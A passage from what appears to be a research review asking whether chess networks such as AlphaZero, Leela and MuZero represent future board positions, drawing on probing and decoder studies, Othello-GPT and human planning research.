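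Neuroscientists have gone further and decoded plans from brains. Rats have place cells, each of which becomes active when the animal is in a particular location. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, the cells for places along the possible paths become active in turn, as if the rat were already there. The decoded path often matches the one the rat then takes. Researchers can decode these paths only because the same cells represent both the rat's actual location and the places ahead of it. Wichers and colleagues assumed that their chess network also represents current and future boards in the same way, which wasn't unreasonable given the findings in rats. But a location in a maze is much simpler than a chess position, and the comparable human studies in the review also used fairly simple tasks.

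### PARADISE, a program that plans in words and checks on a board

*Using Plans in Chess* (Wilkins, 1979) describes PARADISE (Pattern Recognition Applied to Directing Search), a computer program that also combines aims with calculation. It searches for the best move in sharp middlegame positions, using a large stock of chess knowledge written as production rules, which have the form "if the position contains this pattern, then do that".

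PARADISE first analyses the position without trying any moves, using rules to produce plans. It then searches a small tree of real positions, using the plans to choose which moves to try. In the earlier puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6, a plan might be "give up the knight to open the h-file, then check with the rook". The search would then test whether Black can escape.

PARADISE searches a tree of only tens of positions, but it has no depth limit and has found combinations as long as 19 moves. Without plans, a program that tried just three moves at every turn would have to search more than a billion lines of that length.

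Abstract plans can also be useful in tactical positions, where they guide the program's search. But PARADISE tests each plan on the board before accepting it, so the program as a whole contains both written plans and legal future positions. If a network worked like PARADISE, a good board decoder should still find some future positions.

Wilkins designed PARADISE this way, so the program shows that the arrangement works, but not whether people or networks do the same.

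### How much this says about a network

Much of the human evidence comes from what players say, and speech is slow. Gobet's masters mentioned about one position every twelve seconds. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that in brain recordings from simpler tasks, imagined steps follow one another in less than a second. A chess player may see a familiar sequence all at once and mention only its first move. If so, the transcripts contain fewer concrete positions than the players considered.

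The aims in a transcript are uncertain for a different reason. A player may say "attack on the kingside" because the phrase is common in chess books, while something else determines the move. Showing that the aim influenced the move would require changing the aim and checking whether the move changed too, much as activation patching changes a network's activations to see whether its output changes.

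Researchers still use the think-aloud method. Przewoźnik and Biela (2024), in *Thinking Aloud Indicators in Chess Players' Complex Problem-Solving in a Three-Move Experiment*, collected 200 pages of transcripts from 16 advanced players and extracted nine measures, such as the number of moves considered. Such counts help compare how much people search, but they leave out what a player was trying to do. Saariluoma (2001), in *Chess and content-oriented psychology of thinking*, argues more broadly that psychologists' usual concepts, such as memory capacity and the format of mental images, can't explain the contents of a player's thoughts.

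The choice of positions also matters. De Groot's main position contains a winning capture, and Saariluoma and Wilkins used tactical positions too. In quiet positions there is less to calculate, so aims may well play a larger part. This is consistent with a study of more than 12 million online games, in which people spent more time on positions where deeper search would improve their move, and stronger players did this more. But there is least evidence about what players think in quiet positions, where the abstract-plan hypothesis is most plausible.

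Even a complete account of human planning would apply only partly to AlphaZero. People have a strong reason to leave details out, because their short-term memory holds perhaps four chunks. AlphaZero's network carries 16,384 numbers from layer to layer and copies them forward by default, so it has much less need to leave details out. But it has less time to revisit an idea, because a forward pass goes through each layer only once. The Swiss expert could consider the pawn move to b4, spend almost five minutes on other ideas and then come back to it.

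Euwe's five seconds may therefore be a better comparison for a forward pass than the Swiss expert's thirteen minutes. Gobet says that players do very little search in that time. Yet Euwe produced an evaluation and a promising move, which is roughly what the value head and policy head produce. In this comparison, the expert's slow calculation corresponds to MCTS, and the network might need no plan during a forward pass. Or it might retrieve a plan as part of recognising the position, as template theory suggests that people do.

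Human players and AlphaZero also learn differently. People read chess books and talk to each other, so they pick up ready-made ideas such as a kingside attack. AlphaZero's network learned only to predict the search's choices and the results of games. Training could lead it to represent a kingside attack if that helped with those predictions, but never required it to explain its moves.

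## Why a plan inside a network may not decode into a valid board

AlphaZero's training loss depends only on the network's two outputs, apart from a small penalty on large parameters. A network that stored a future position as a complete board would score no better than one that produced the same outputs without storing it. So training doesn't require any inner layer to hold a future board, or the later layers to keep the current one.

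### Summaries that merge boards

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards, have worked out how much detail such a program can discard and still choose well. They call the simplification a state abstraction, a function φ that maps each full state *s* to a simpler one, φ(*s*). It usually maps many full states to the same simpler state.

Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, list five kinds. The strictest preserves the rewards and the transitions between states. Bisimulation, an example of this kind, has a formal definition in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026). States *s* and *s*′ are equivalent only if, for every action *a* and every class *C* of equivalent states,

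*r*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*′, *a*) and Σ *P*(*u* | *s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*u* | *s*′, *a*), summing over all states *u* in *C*

Here *r* is the immediate reward, and *P* is the probability that the action leads to state *u*. Few chess boards would merge under this rule. Two boards that differ by one black pawn usually would not merge, because the pawn has moves on one board that it lacks on the other.

The other four kinds keep progressively less: the value of each action under every policy, the value of each action under best play, the best action with its value, and finally the best action alone. If *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is the value of action *a* under best play, the middle one of these five merges two states only when

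*Q*\*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*\*(*s*′, *a*) for every action *a*

Many chess boards could merge under the looser rules. In the earlier puzzle, White forces checkmate with knight to g6 and rook to h4. Suppose Black also has a pawn on the far side of the board, and the mate works whether the pawn is on a7 or a6. The best move and the result are the same on both boards, so a summary containing only those is the same too. A decoder can't recover the pawn's square from this summary, however long it is trained, because the information isn't there. If the two boards are equally common, the decoder's best estimate is a 50% chance for each square.

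*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) applies this idea to neural networks by treating a hidden state as the summary and the remaining layers as the part that computes a value from it. The information in the summary depends on the training objective. According to *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024), an encoder trained through a value function learns to keep what it needs to predict future reward, while other objectives train it to predict the next hidden state or the next observation. AlphaZero's loss has no term for predicting the next board position.

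This shows only that a network may discard the board. AlphaZero probably keeps much of the current position, because its layers copy their numbers forward by default.

A network that plans also has reason to keep more than its final answer. Walsh and colleagues describe a small grid world in which each state consists of a position given by two coordinates, a colour and a counter. A program needs both coordinates to preserve the best action and its value. It needs only one to preserve the best action alone, but planning with just that coordinate can lead to a suboptimal policy.

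### Models that are right only about values

A planner needs some way to predict where its actions lead, as well as a summary of the present. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked how accurate those predictions have to be. Their definition uses the Bellman operator, which re-rates each state by looking one step ahead:

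*T*_π *v*(*s*) = E[ *r*(*s*, *A*) + γ*v*(*S*′) ]

The policy π chooses an action *A*, which leads to the next state *S*′. The function *v* rates that state, γ discounts later rewards, and E takes the average over possible outcomes. A learned model makes its own predictions of rewards and next states, so it has its own operator, *T̃*_π. The model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions *V*, if

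*T*_π *v* = *T̃*_π *v* for every π in Π and every *v* in *V*

The model can therefore predict the wrong next state, as long as its rating is right. If a chess move leads to a position worth 0.6, the model could predict a different position worth 0.6, or a mixture of positions whose values average 0.6. Even a perfect decoder would then show the wrong board or an impossible one, although the planner would still choose the right move.

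This freedom shrinks as the model has to be right for more policies and rating functions. In an environment with ten states and two actions, the transition probabilities contain 180 free numbers. If the model has to be right for two independent policies and five independent rating functions, Grimm and colleagues' formula leaves at most 100 dimensions of freedom. With ten independent rating functions it leaves none, and the model has to match the environment exactly. Nobody knows where a chess network would fall on this scale.

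Grimm and colleagues also found that in simple tasks, such as catching a falling object or balancing a pole on a cart, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state. The advantage was greatest when the models had little capacity.

Value equivalence fits MuZero best because MuZero learns the model that its search uses. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) describes a formal link between MuZero's loss and value equivalence, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a model of this type can predict values correctly even if its predictions of full observations are wrong. AlphaZero's search uses the actual rules of chess, so value equivalence applies to its network only if the network has learned its own model, which is disputed.

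### Five explanations

Several quite different things could make a decoder produce an impossible board, and more than one could be true of the same network.

| Explanation | What it predicts | A test that would separate it |
|---|---|---|
| The network has no plan | The chosen move may be readable in late layers, but information about later moves has no special effect on it | Patch squares that matter only later in the line, and compare the effect with patches elsewhere |
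| The layer stores a future board in a different coordinate system | A decoder trained on that layer recovers the board, while one trained on the first layer fails | Train a decoder for each layer on known future boards, and train the same decoder on the input for comparison |
| The layer stores several candidate moves together | Errors fall on the start and end squares of plausible moves, and vanish when only one move is legal | Compare forced positions with positions that offer several good moves |
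| The layer stores only moves or changes | Probes find future moves but not their side effects, such as a line that a move opens | Probe for the side effects as well as the moves |
| The plan is an abstract aim | A probe for the aim predicts later play, even where no particular future move is readable | Strengthen the aim artificially, and check whether many different moves that serve it gain probability |

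The comparison with the input matters even more for a decoder than for a probe, because a large enough decoder could learn some chess and predict the future board on its own.

The absence of a plan is the hardest of the five to establish. A failed probe or patch may have targeted the wrong layer or the wrong kind of information, so being confident that there is no plan requires many well-designed tests that all fail to find one.

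### A queen in three places

An invented example shows how a decoder could turn an ordinary plan into an invalid board. A network has a queen on d1. At some middle layer, it assigns a weight of 0.45 to moving the queen to h5, 0.35 to moving it to d7, and 0.20 to leaving it on d1. Both destinations are empty and both moves are legal.

A decoder that judges each square separately will at best report a queen on h5 with probability 0.45, on d7 with 0.35, and on d1 with 0.20. Drawing a board requires a rule for turning these probabilities into pieces. If the rule places a piece wherever the probability exceeds 0.5, the board has no queen. A threshold of 0.3 gives two queens, on h5 and d7. A threshold of 0.4 happens to give exactly one, on h5, and the result looks like a valid queen move.

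Choosing the most likely content of each square doesn't help, since h5 is more likely to be empty (0.55) than to hold the queen. Drawing each square's content at random according to its probabilities doesn't help either, because about 54% of the resulting boards would have no queen or more than one.

Each possibility the network represents is a concrete, legal board. The decoder goes wrong because it loses the information that the three squares are alternatives. A decoder that scored whole boards instead of individual squares could choose the board with the queen on h5, or list all three boards with their weights.

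This resembles the stray pieces and occasional valid queen moves that Wichers and colleagues reported, but the resemblance doesn't show what caused them. They didn't publish the probabilities behind their boards, and a mixture of queen moves wouldn't explain why a rook disappeared from one board. Their GAN loss should have pushed the decoder towards a single realistic board, yet it made no noticeable difference. That counts somewhat against the mixture explanation, unless the adversarial training didn't work on chess.

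Results from Leela still make mixtures plausible. When Sandmann and colleagues applied the logit lens to each layer, the spread of probability over moves stayed roughly constant from the first layer to the last. The network reordered the moves instead of gradually settling on one. In one puzzle, it ranked queen moves highest at the input, then captures, then checks, then a quiet rook move, and only at the end the winning knight sacrifice. A decoder trained to show the board after the final move would have quite different rankings to work from in the middle layers.

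The early queen moves appeared before any square had received information from another, so they can only reflect a general tendency to favour the queen. If AlphaZero's network has a similar tendency, some of the valid queen moves that Wichers and colleagues saw may have come from that tendency rather than from the position.

### Formats that shift between layers

A change of coordinates can produce the same two queens. Suppose an early layer uses one number, *a*, for a queen on h5 and another, *b*, for a queen on d7. A later layer stores the same information as *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. If the queen is definitely on h5, then *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so the later layer holds 1 and 1. A decoder trained on the early layer reads these as a queen on each square, although the network isn't undecided between the squares and has lost no information. Adding and subtracting the two numbers, then halving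 the results, recovers *a* and *b*.

Researchers met this problem in language models several years ago. The logit lens reads a hidden state *h* at layer ℓ by rescaling it and applying the matrix *W* that the model uses to score possible next words:

LogitLens(*h*_ℓ) = LayerNorm(*h*_ℓ) *W*

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens worked for some models and failed for others. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, it often returned the input word instead of a plausible next word. The chess decoder failed in a somewhat similar way, since many of its boards resembled the current position.

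One cause was what the researchers call representational drift, where different layers represent the same feature differently. They compared the statistical structure of hidden states across the layers of Pythia 12B, another language model, and it differed more the further apart the layers were. The last layer often changed sharply from those before it. Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a small translator for each layer:

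TunedLens(*h*_ℓ) = LogitLens(*A*_ℓ*h*_ℓ + *b*_ℓ)

The matrix *A*_ℓ changes the coordinates and the vector *b*_ℓ shifts them. The researchers trained both to make the lens match the model's final prediction, without changing the model. The translated predictions were much closer to the final ones. A translator trained on one layer usually worked almost as well on neighbouring layers, but it did worse where the layers' statistics were less alike.

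If representations drift across the layers of AlphaZero's network as they do in the language models Belrose and colleagues studied, a decoder trained only on the first and last shared layers would be least reliable in the middle layers, where Wichers and colleagues were looking for plans. A convolutional chess network may drift less or more than a language model. Since the current board is known, unlike the future boards, one could estimate the drift by checking how well the first layer's decoder recovers the current board from each later layer.

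A translator must be trained towards a known target, which limits how far the remedy can be applied to chess. The network's final output can be the target for the present move. But Sandmann and colleagues avoided this kind of training for Leela because they wanted to study disagreement between a middle layer and the final output, and the training penalises that disagreement.

In readings from an untrained logit lens, the ranking of moves in the early and middle layers had almost no correlation with the final ranking, which emerged only in the last few layers. The readings don't look garbled by drift, which could also produce this result, because moves chosen from later layers played better. Moves chosen from the input encoding alone played at an Elo rating of 351. The rating was 1082 after 11 of the 15 layers and 1670 after 14, compared with 2268 for the full network. So the middle layers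 seem to hold real preferences that differ from the final ones, although some drift may still lower their apparent playing strength. A tuned lens could have hidden this difference by translating each early preference into a guess at the final move.

### Moves without boards

AlphaZero's output can specify a move without describing the rest of the board. Silver and colleagues allow 73 moves from each square: 56 combine one of eight directions with a distance of one to seven squares, eight are knight moves, and nine are pawn promotions to a piece other than a queen. The queen's move from d1 to h5 is encoded as "from d1, four squares diagonally up and to the right", which doesn't identify the moving piece or include any information about the others.

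A network could store future moves just as compactly. Choosing one of 4,672 moves takes about 12 bits, so a line of three moves takes about 37. Recording a single board square by square, with one of twelve kinds of piece or nothing on each square, takes up to 237 bits. A network with thousands of activations may not need to save this space, but it also gains nothing from copying thirty pieces that haven't moved.

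Stored moves and the current board together determine the future position exactly, whereas a merged summary loses it permanently. To recover that position, a decoder would have to carry out the moves, which a decoder trained to copy boards has never learned to do. It would therefore miss the plan even if the plan were complete and concrete. Researchers have found signs of future moves on particular squares in both the Sokoban network and Leela, which makes this explanation a strong competitor to abstract planning.

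### The case against abstract plans

Chess tactics depend on exact squares. An attack on the kingside may win with the rook on h4 and lose with it on g4, so a plan that doesn't distinguish the two positions isn't enough to pick the right move. Training penalizes a network for missing such distinctions. If the search puts all its visits on one winning move, a network that gives that move a probability of 0.9 has a policy loss of about 0.11. A network that represents only the general idea of attacking, and spreads its probability evenly over five attacking moves including the winning one, has a loss of about 1.61.

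Real targets can be nearly this sharp. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates training targets on puzzles that Leela gets wrong even though one of its earlier layers had the right move. On average, the search put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. The researchers think these positions probably never came up in training, but if they had, the network would have needed the exact move.

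Leela's policy head computes each move's score from just two squares, as Jenner and colleagues explain, and AlphaZero's output is also organized by starting square. So a general intention to attack the kingside can't select a move until some layer has turned it into numbers on the right squares, and probes or patches should be able to find those numbers.

Neither argument rules out an aim in the middle layers. A network could first favour moves near the enemy king and then work out which of them succeeds, much as PARADISE used its written plans to select moves for testing. In quiet positions, several moves may be about equally good, so the search tends to spread its visits among them and training penalizes a vague aim less. It is hard to believe, though, that a network could play sharp positions well while planning *only* in abstract terms.

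### Search in a fixed number of layers

MCTS can keep searching until its time runs out, but a forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can't keep searching until the position becomes clear. At most, it can approximate such a search with a fixed series of steps, such as proposing moves, rating them and discarding the worst. Each step is itself a heuristic, a learned rule that usually gives a good answer.

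This blurs the line between planning and following heuristics. In the knight fork example again, a network might merely favour squares from which a knight attacks both king and rook. It might also represent that the king will have to move, and perhaps that the knight will then take the rook. A learned rule could supply each step, but a network that reaches the last one is using a particular future move to choose its present move, which is look-ahead as defined here. So showing that a network consists of heuristics doesn't show that it never looks ahead.

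The limit on depth restricts only steps that must happen one after another. Each layer processes all 64 squares at once, so a network could examine several candidate moves in parallel. AlphaZero's network needs about four of its 20 layers to move information across the board, so it can do this about five times in succession, while Leela can do it in every layer. Either seems enough for a short forced line, but neither network can calculate for longer when a position is difficult.

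An approximate search may never represent the full board position after any of the moves it compares. To decide between two captures, for example, a network could count the attackers and defenders of each square and estimate what would remain after the exchanges. It would then be comparing the captures' consequences using only a few numbers about a few squares. A board decoder would most likely show the current position with some errors around those squares.

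## Decoders trained on the hidden states they read

Wichers and colleagues trained their chess decoder on two layers and then applied it to the layers in between, which may store boards in a different format. To avoid this problem, researchers can train a decoder on the layer it will read. They collect hidden states from that layer, pair each with the board it should represent, and train the decoder to produce the board from the hidden state. The layer's format then doesn't matter, as long as the decoder can learn it.

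Nobody knows which future positions a chess network considers, if any, so researchers have worked mostly with systems where a known sequence of moves determines the correct board.

### A board the network never saw

The best-known work of this kind concerns Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip enemy discs trapped in a line between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game as a list of squares and learned to predict the next legal move. It never received a board or the rules, and nothing in its training rewarded winning. Yet on games it hadn't seen, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Leaving out every training game that began with one particular move raised the error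 rate only to 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the network's accuracy.

The researchers tested whether Othello-GPT computes the board state from the moves by training probes on each of its eight layers to classify every square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, misclassified at least 20% of squares. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7%.

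A flexible probe can learn the task by itself, as Garg (2026) notes in *How High Is 0.6?*, so this nonlinear probe may be working out the board rather than reading it from the network. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by testing the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. It got about 26% of squares wrong, so it couldn't reconstruct the board from just any scrambled record of the moves. But a trained network might contain a partial calculation of the board that the probe completes.

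Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation, which is that the probes had been looking for the wrong labels. Othello-GPT doesn't record discs as black or white. It records whether they belong to the player whose turn it is. Let *m* be +1 for a disc that belongs to that player and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. If *c* is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

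*c* = *m* × *t*

A disc that counts as "mine" is black on one turn and white on the next. No weighted sum of *m* (whether the disc is "mine") and *t* (whose turn it is) gives the right colour in all four cases, so a linear probe can't recover the colour from them. A nonlinear probe can, because it can learn to multiply them. When Nanda and colleagues changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", the best linear probe's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%, slightly higher than that of the best nonlinear probe with the old labels.

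A probe could reach even the 75% without telling the two colours apart. About 53% of the squares in the data were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would get about 76% right. Garg recommends comparing every probe score with a baseline like this to show how much simple features of the input already predict. Other networks seem to learn the board too. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven language models on Othello moves and matched their internal features to the board without using labelled boards, with up to 99% accuracy.

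Othello-GPT also uses this board to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues altered one square by adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the hidden state at every layer. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing or illegal move as an error. The predictions averaged 2.7 errors without the change to the hidden state, 0.10 when the change flipped a disc, and 0.02 when it erased one.

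### The present board is not a plan

All of this concerns the current position. Othello-GPT has to track the board to determine which moves are legal. Looking ahead would not have helped it predict the moves in its training games, because they were random. AlphaZero receives the current board as input, so it doesn't have to work it out.

The Othello work is still useful for chess because it shows that a small mismatch in labels can easily make a decoder misread a board. AlphaZero's input grids already separate pieces into "mine" and "yours" according to whose turn it is. If an inner layer stored the position after the network's next move in the same format, the opponent would be the player to move, so the two labels would swap. A decoder built on the assumption that pieces stay in their original grids would then give every piece the wrong colour, even though the hidden state contained a complete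 and legal future position.

Othello-GPT also records changes to the board. A linear probe identified which discs the latest move had flipped, with an F1 score of about 97 out of 100. F1 penalises both missed flips and false alarms. When the researchers removed the information that one disc had flipped, the network mostly predicted moves that would be legal if that disc hadn't flipped.

The network doesn't always seem to need the whole board. In the second half of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where all 64 squares were right. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty, perhaps based on whether an empty square is on the border or surrounded by the current player's discs. Changing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in these late positions, so it probably uses both the board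 and the simpler rules. A chess network could also contain a board that can be decoded, yet choose some of its moves without using it.

### MuZero: hidden states that stand for future positions

With MuZero, researchers can test a decoder on actual future positions. AlphaZero's search uses the rules of chess to produce each new position. MuZero has no rules to consult within its search, so it learns a substitute, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out as three functions:

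*s*⁰ = *h*(*o*)

(*r*ᵏ, *s*ᵏ) = *g*(*s*ᵏ⁻¹, *a*ᵏ)

(*p*ᵏ, *v*ᵏ) = *f*(*s*ᵏ)

The function *h* turns the observed position *o* into a hidden state *s*⁰. To try a move *a*¹, the search gives *g* the move and *s*⁰, and *g* returns a predicted reward *r*¹ and a new hidden state *s*¹. The search can then give *g* a reply to that move, and so on, in a process researchers call unrolling. At each step, *f* supplies the move probabilities *p* and the value *v* that guide the search.

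MuZero plans by using MCTS to compare lines of play made of these hidden states. The moves leading to each state determine which board it should represent, but MuZero's ordinary training doesn't require the states to describe boards.

For *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Hung Guei and three colleagues added a decoder to MuZero and trained it on 9×9 Go, on Gomoku (a game of getting five stones in a row) and on three Atari video games. They decoded hidden states after unrolling 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 moves, and compared them with the true boards. In both board games, the decoded boards stayed accurate for a few moves and became blurry later, most visibly after 20. MuZero had never unrolled more than five moves during training. Gomoku boards came out worse than Go boards, with some misplaced stones even before any moves were unrolled, probably because the Gomoku board was larger, at 15×15.

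The researchers also decoded the states in one of MuZero's Gomoku search trees. Legal positions produced accurate boards, but impossible ones, such as those reached by placing a stone on an occupied point or playing on after a win, came out blurred. In one branch, White completed a row of five after Black had won, yet the predicted value still indicated a win for Black. Across 500 games, the values remained accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. So even in a system designed to plan, a hidden state can carry a usable value when its decoded board is hard to read.

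The search can tolerate some error in these states. In Go, averaging the values of several successive states gave a smaller error than a single unrolled value, apparently because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. According to *What model does MuZero learn?*, MuZero's learned model does poorly on ways of playing unlike those in its training, but the policy steers the search towards moves where the model is more accurate.

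### Training a network to be readable

Guei and colleagues didn't attach their decoder to a finished network. They trained it together with MuZero by minimising

*L* = *L*(MuZero) + λ*L*(decoder)

where the decoder loss measures the difference between decoded and true boards, for the current position and for five unrolled moves. For the board games they set λ to 1. Reducing this loss changes MuZero's own parameters as well as the decoder's, so training pushed the hidden states towards a form that the decoder could read. The clear boards show that a planner can work with readable hidden states. They are much weaker evidence that MuZero would have stored boards if left alone.

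Training with a decoder didn't obviously make the networks play worse. Guei and colleagues had each network with a decoder play 200 games against one trained without it, whose rating they fixed at 1000.

| Game | Elo with decoder | Elo without decoder | Expected score with decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | 1089 | 1000 | about 62% |
| Gomoku | 1049 | 1000 | about 57% |

The 89-point difference in Go looks like ordinary variation between training runs rather than a benefit of the decoder. The researchers trained Go networks with eight combinations of weights for the decoder loss and for another loss that keeps hidden states consistent. The networks' ratings averaged about 1013 and ranged from 919 to 1131, with no clear trend. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) likewise reports that a decoder loss hardly changed MuZero's performance, although MuZero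 usually started learning sooner with it. In one variant on Acrobot, a task where a program swings up a jointed arm, MuZero got no reward without the decoder loss, which suggests that the ordinary training signal can leave the learned model lacking some useful detail.

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, looked at MuZero without a decoder loss, on two small control problems. In one of them, MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Its true state is just two numbers, the car's position and velocity. MuZero encoded these in four numbers, and when the researchers plotted the encodings, they found that most of the original two-number grid was still recognisable. Training had stretched and compressed parts of it, moving states with very different values further apart. So some of the true state can survive in a network that has no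 direct reason to preserve it.

The researchers encoded each real state along a successful run, then unrolled the same actions from the first state, using *g* to predict the later states. The two paths should have represented the same events, but across experiments they repeatedly ended up in different parts of the space. A decoder trained on encoded observations would therefore be unreliable on the predicted states, which are the ones MuZero plans with.

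Wichers and colleagues had assumed that their chess network didn't change format in this way. Yet the predicted states were still useful. In a single run of another test, MuZero agents could keep solving MountainCar while seeing the real state only once every ten steps. Adding either a decoder loss or a loss that penalised the gap between the two paths brought the paths closer together. Each also sped up learning on MountainCar, but not on CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart.

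MountainCar has no opponent or pieces, so results from it can't establish what happens in a board game. A cleaner test would be to train MuZero on Go with no decoder loss, freeze it, and then train a new decoder for each number of unrolled moves. If those decoders recovered the boards, MuZero would have preserved them without being trained to. Applying the current-board decoder to the same unrolled states would also measure how often it misses a future board that a decoder trained on those states can recover.

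### Asking Leela about future boards

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, built a much more flexible reader called QUEEN. It connects a Leela network to a language model with three billion parameters. This Leela has 240 million parameters, about twice as many as the T82 network in the look-ahead studies. Leela processes the position, and added attention layers, which the researchers call a bridge, let the language model draw on hidden states from every layer of Leela as it writes.

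The researchers first taught the system to answer questions about chess positions. They froze both networks and trained only the bridge and some new word-like tokens for the squares and pieces. Leela's hidden states therefore couldn't adapt to the reader, unlike those of MuZero with a decoder loss. A program generated and checked the answers. The accuracies on positions outside the training set were as follows.

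| What the question is about | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces on the current board | Which pieces are on the g-file? | 99.97% |
| Pieces on a future board | Which pieces are on the fourth rank after White's bishop goes to h4? | 99.97% |
| Moves and attacks on the current board | Which pieces can give check? | 98.97% |
| Moves and attacks on a future board | Which pieces attack or defend d5 after White's pawn goes to e4? | 96.07% |

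The system can describe a future board almost perfectly, but each question about a future board names the one to eight moves that lead there. The question goes to the language model, and Leela receives only the current position, so Leela's hidden states are the same whichever moves the question names. The result therefore doesn't show that the system succeeded where the earlier chess decoder failed.

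Leela's hidden states can't contain a separate board for every sequence of moves the decoder might be asked about. With about 30 legal moves per turn, there are more than 600 billion sequences of eight moves. The decoder has to get the current position from Leela and then work out what the named moves do to it, much as Othello-GPT works out a board from a list of moves. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that Leela had already represented the future board.

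The accuracy also depends on the language model that reads the hidden states. On the hardest questions, those about moves and attacks on a future board, a version built on the language model Gemma3 was right only 79.8% of the time, with the same bridge design and the same Leela network. Since Leela's hidden states were the same, the gap of 16 percentage points must come from the language model and how well the bridge learned to work with it.

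Bhaskar and colleagues also tried replacing Leela with a written list of the pieces and their squares, and compared the two versions after a short round of training on written explanations. With Leela, the system had an Elo of 1782 and avoided a mistake on its first move in 73.9% of tactical positions. With the list, it had an Elo of 514, the figure the researchers give for a model that lost every game, and avoided a first-move mistake in only 9.7% of positions. So Leela supplies far more than the location of the pieces, but the extra information could be about which moves are good or which pieces are in danger, without including any future board. It would be more informative to know how well the version with the list answered questions about future boards, because if it did as well as QUEEN, Leela's hidden states would add nothing to those answers.

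The finished QUEEN also writes out its own best line without being given the moves, and in 68.8% of tactical puzzles that line contained no mistake. But this isn't a direct reading of a plan in Leela either, because QUEEN's language model could have learned to look ahead for itself. After the question-answering stage, the researchers updated the language model over seven rounds, in which QUEEN analysed the positions after several candidate moves and then learned from the combined analysis. QUEEN also writes its line one move at a time, with the earlier moves available as text.

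In positions with at least five moves of nearly equal quality, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time, so its written plan may lead up to a move that Leela would not have played.

A reader like QUEEN could still be a good test of hidden plans if the question left out the moves. Researchers could ask where White's rook will be three moves into the best line, allow only a short answer so that the reader can't calculate in writing, and compare the result with that of a reader given only the current board. Better answers from the reader given Leela's hidden states would suggest that those states help identify the future position, though they might contain a future move rather than a complete board.

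### Choosing moves along one direction

Some chess programs plan without a network that predicts future boards. Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic*, trained a transformer, SOLIS, to turn each position into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training moved the embeddings of two positions closer together if Stockfish gave White a similar chance of winning in both, and further apart if it didn't. Two positions with completely different pieces could therefore have embeddings that were close together.

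The researchers then averaged the embeddings of positions that were certain wins for White, and did the same for Black. If these averages are μ(White) and μ(Black), the difference between them gives what they call the advantage vector:

**a** = (μ(White) − μ(Black)) / ‖μ(White) − μ(Black)‖

To compare moves, SOLIS embeds the position after each one and measures how far the embedding *z* lies in this direction:

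score = *z* · **a**

White prefers a high score and Black a low one. SOLIS keeps the best three moves at each position, then does the same for the replies, and so on. A search five moves deep covers at most 364 positions. SOLIS reached an estimated Elo above 2500 when playing at 50 milliseconds per move against versions of Stockfish with limited strength. In a separate match with both programs searching five moves deep, the larger version of SOLIS scored between 107.5 and 110 points out of 200, depending on how the researchers calculated the score.

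The score reduces each position to a single number, from which no decoder could recover the pieces. The full embedding might still encode some of them, but training favors merging boards that have the same winning chances. SOLIS shows that a planner can compare futures quite well by placing them on a scale from losing to winning, with little need for a description of each board when it chooses.

SOLIS is only a partial example of planning without boards, however, because a program outside the network uses the rules of chess to generate every position that SOLIS embeds, as AlphaZero's search does. To plan this way within a forward pass, a network would also need to estimate how a move changes the score without first being given the resulting board. MuZero learns to make that kind of prediction, but SOLIS doesn't.

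## Evidence that Leela represents specific future moves

Before Jenner and colleagues looked for future moves in Leela, they considered probing it for future boards, which is close to what Wichers and colleagues tried with their decoder. But it was hard to decide what to look for. As with Othello-GPT, a linear probe may succeed with one way of labelling a board and fail with another. Several future boards can also be plausible at once, and a network might represent only the most likely one, each one with its probability, or a separate board for every move it considers.

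A single move is easier to look for. Leela's policy head scores a move from the numbers on its starting square and the square where it lands (the target square), so the researchers guessed that earlier layers store future moves in the same places. If so, in the earlier puzzle, where White gives up a knight on g6 and then mates with the rook, the numbers on d4 or h4 should contain some trace of the rook's move while Leela is still choosing the knight move.

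### Patching the square where the rook will land

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. Each has one winning first move and a principal variation at least three moves long. They used a tiny chess network with 390,000 parameters to remove puzzles that simple heuristics can solve, discarding every puzzle where the network gave more than 10% probability to any of the moves the solver has to find.

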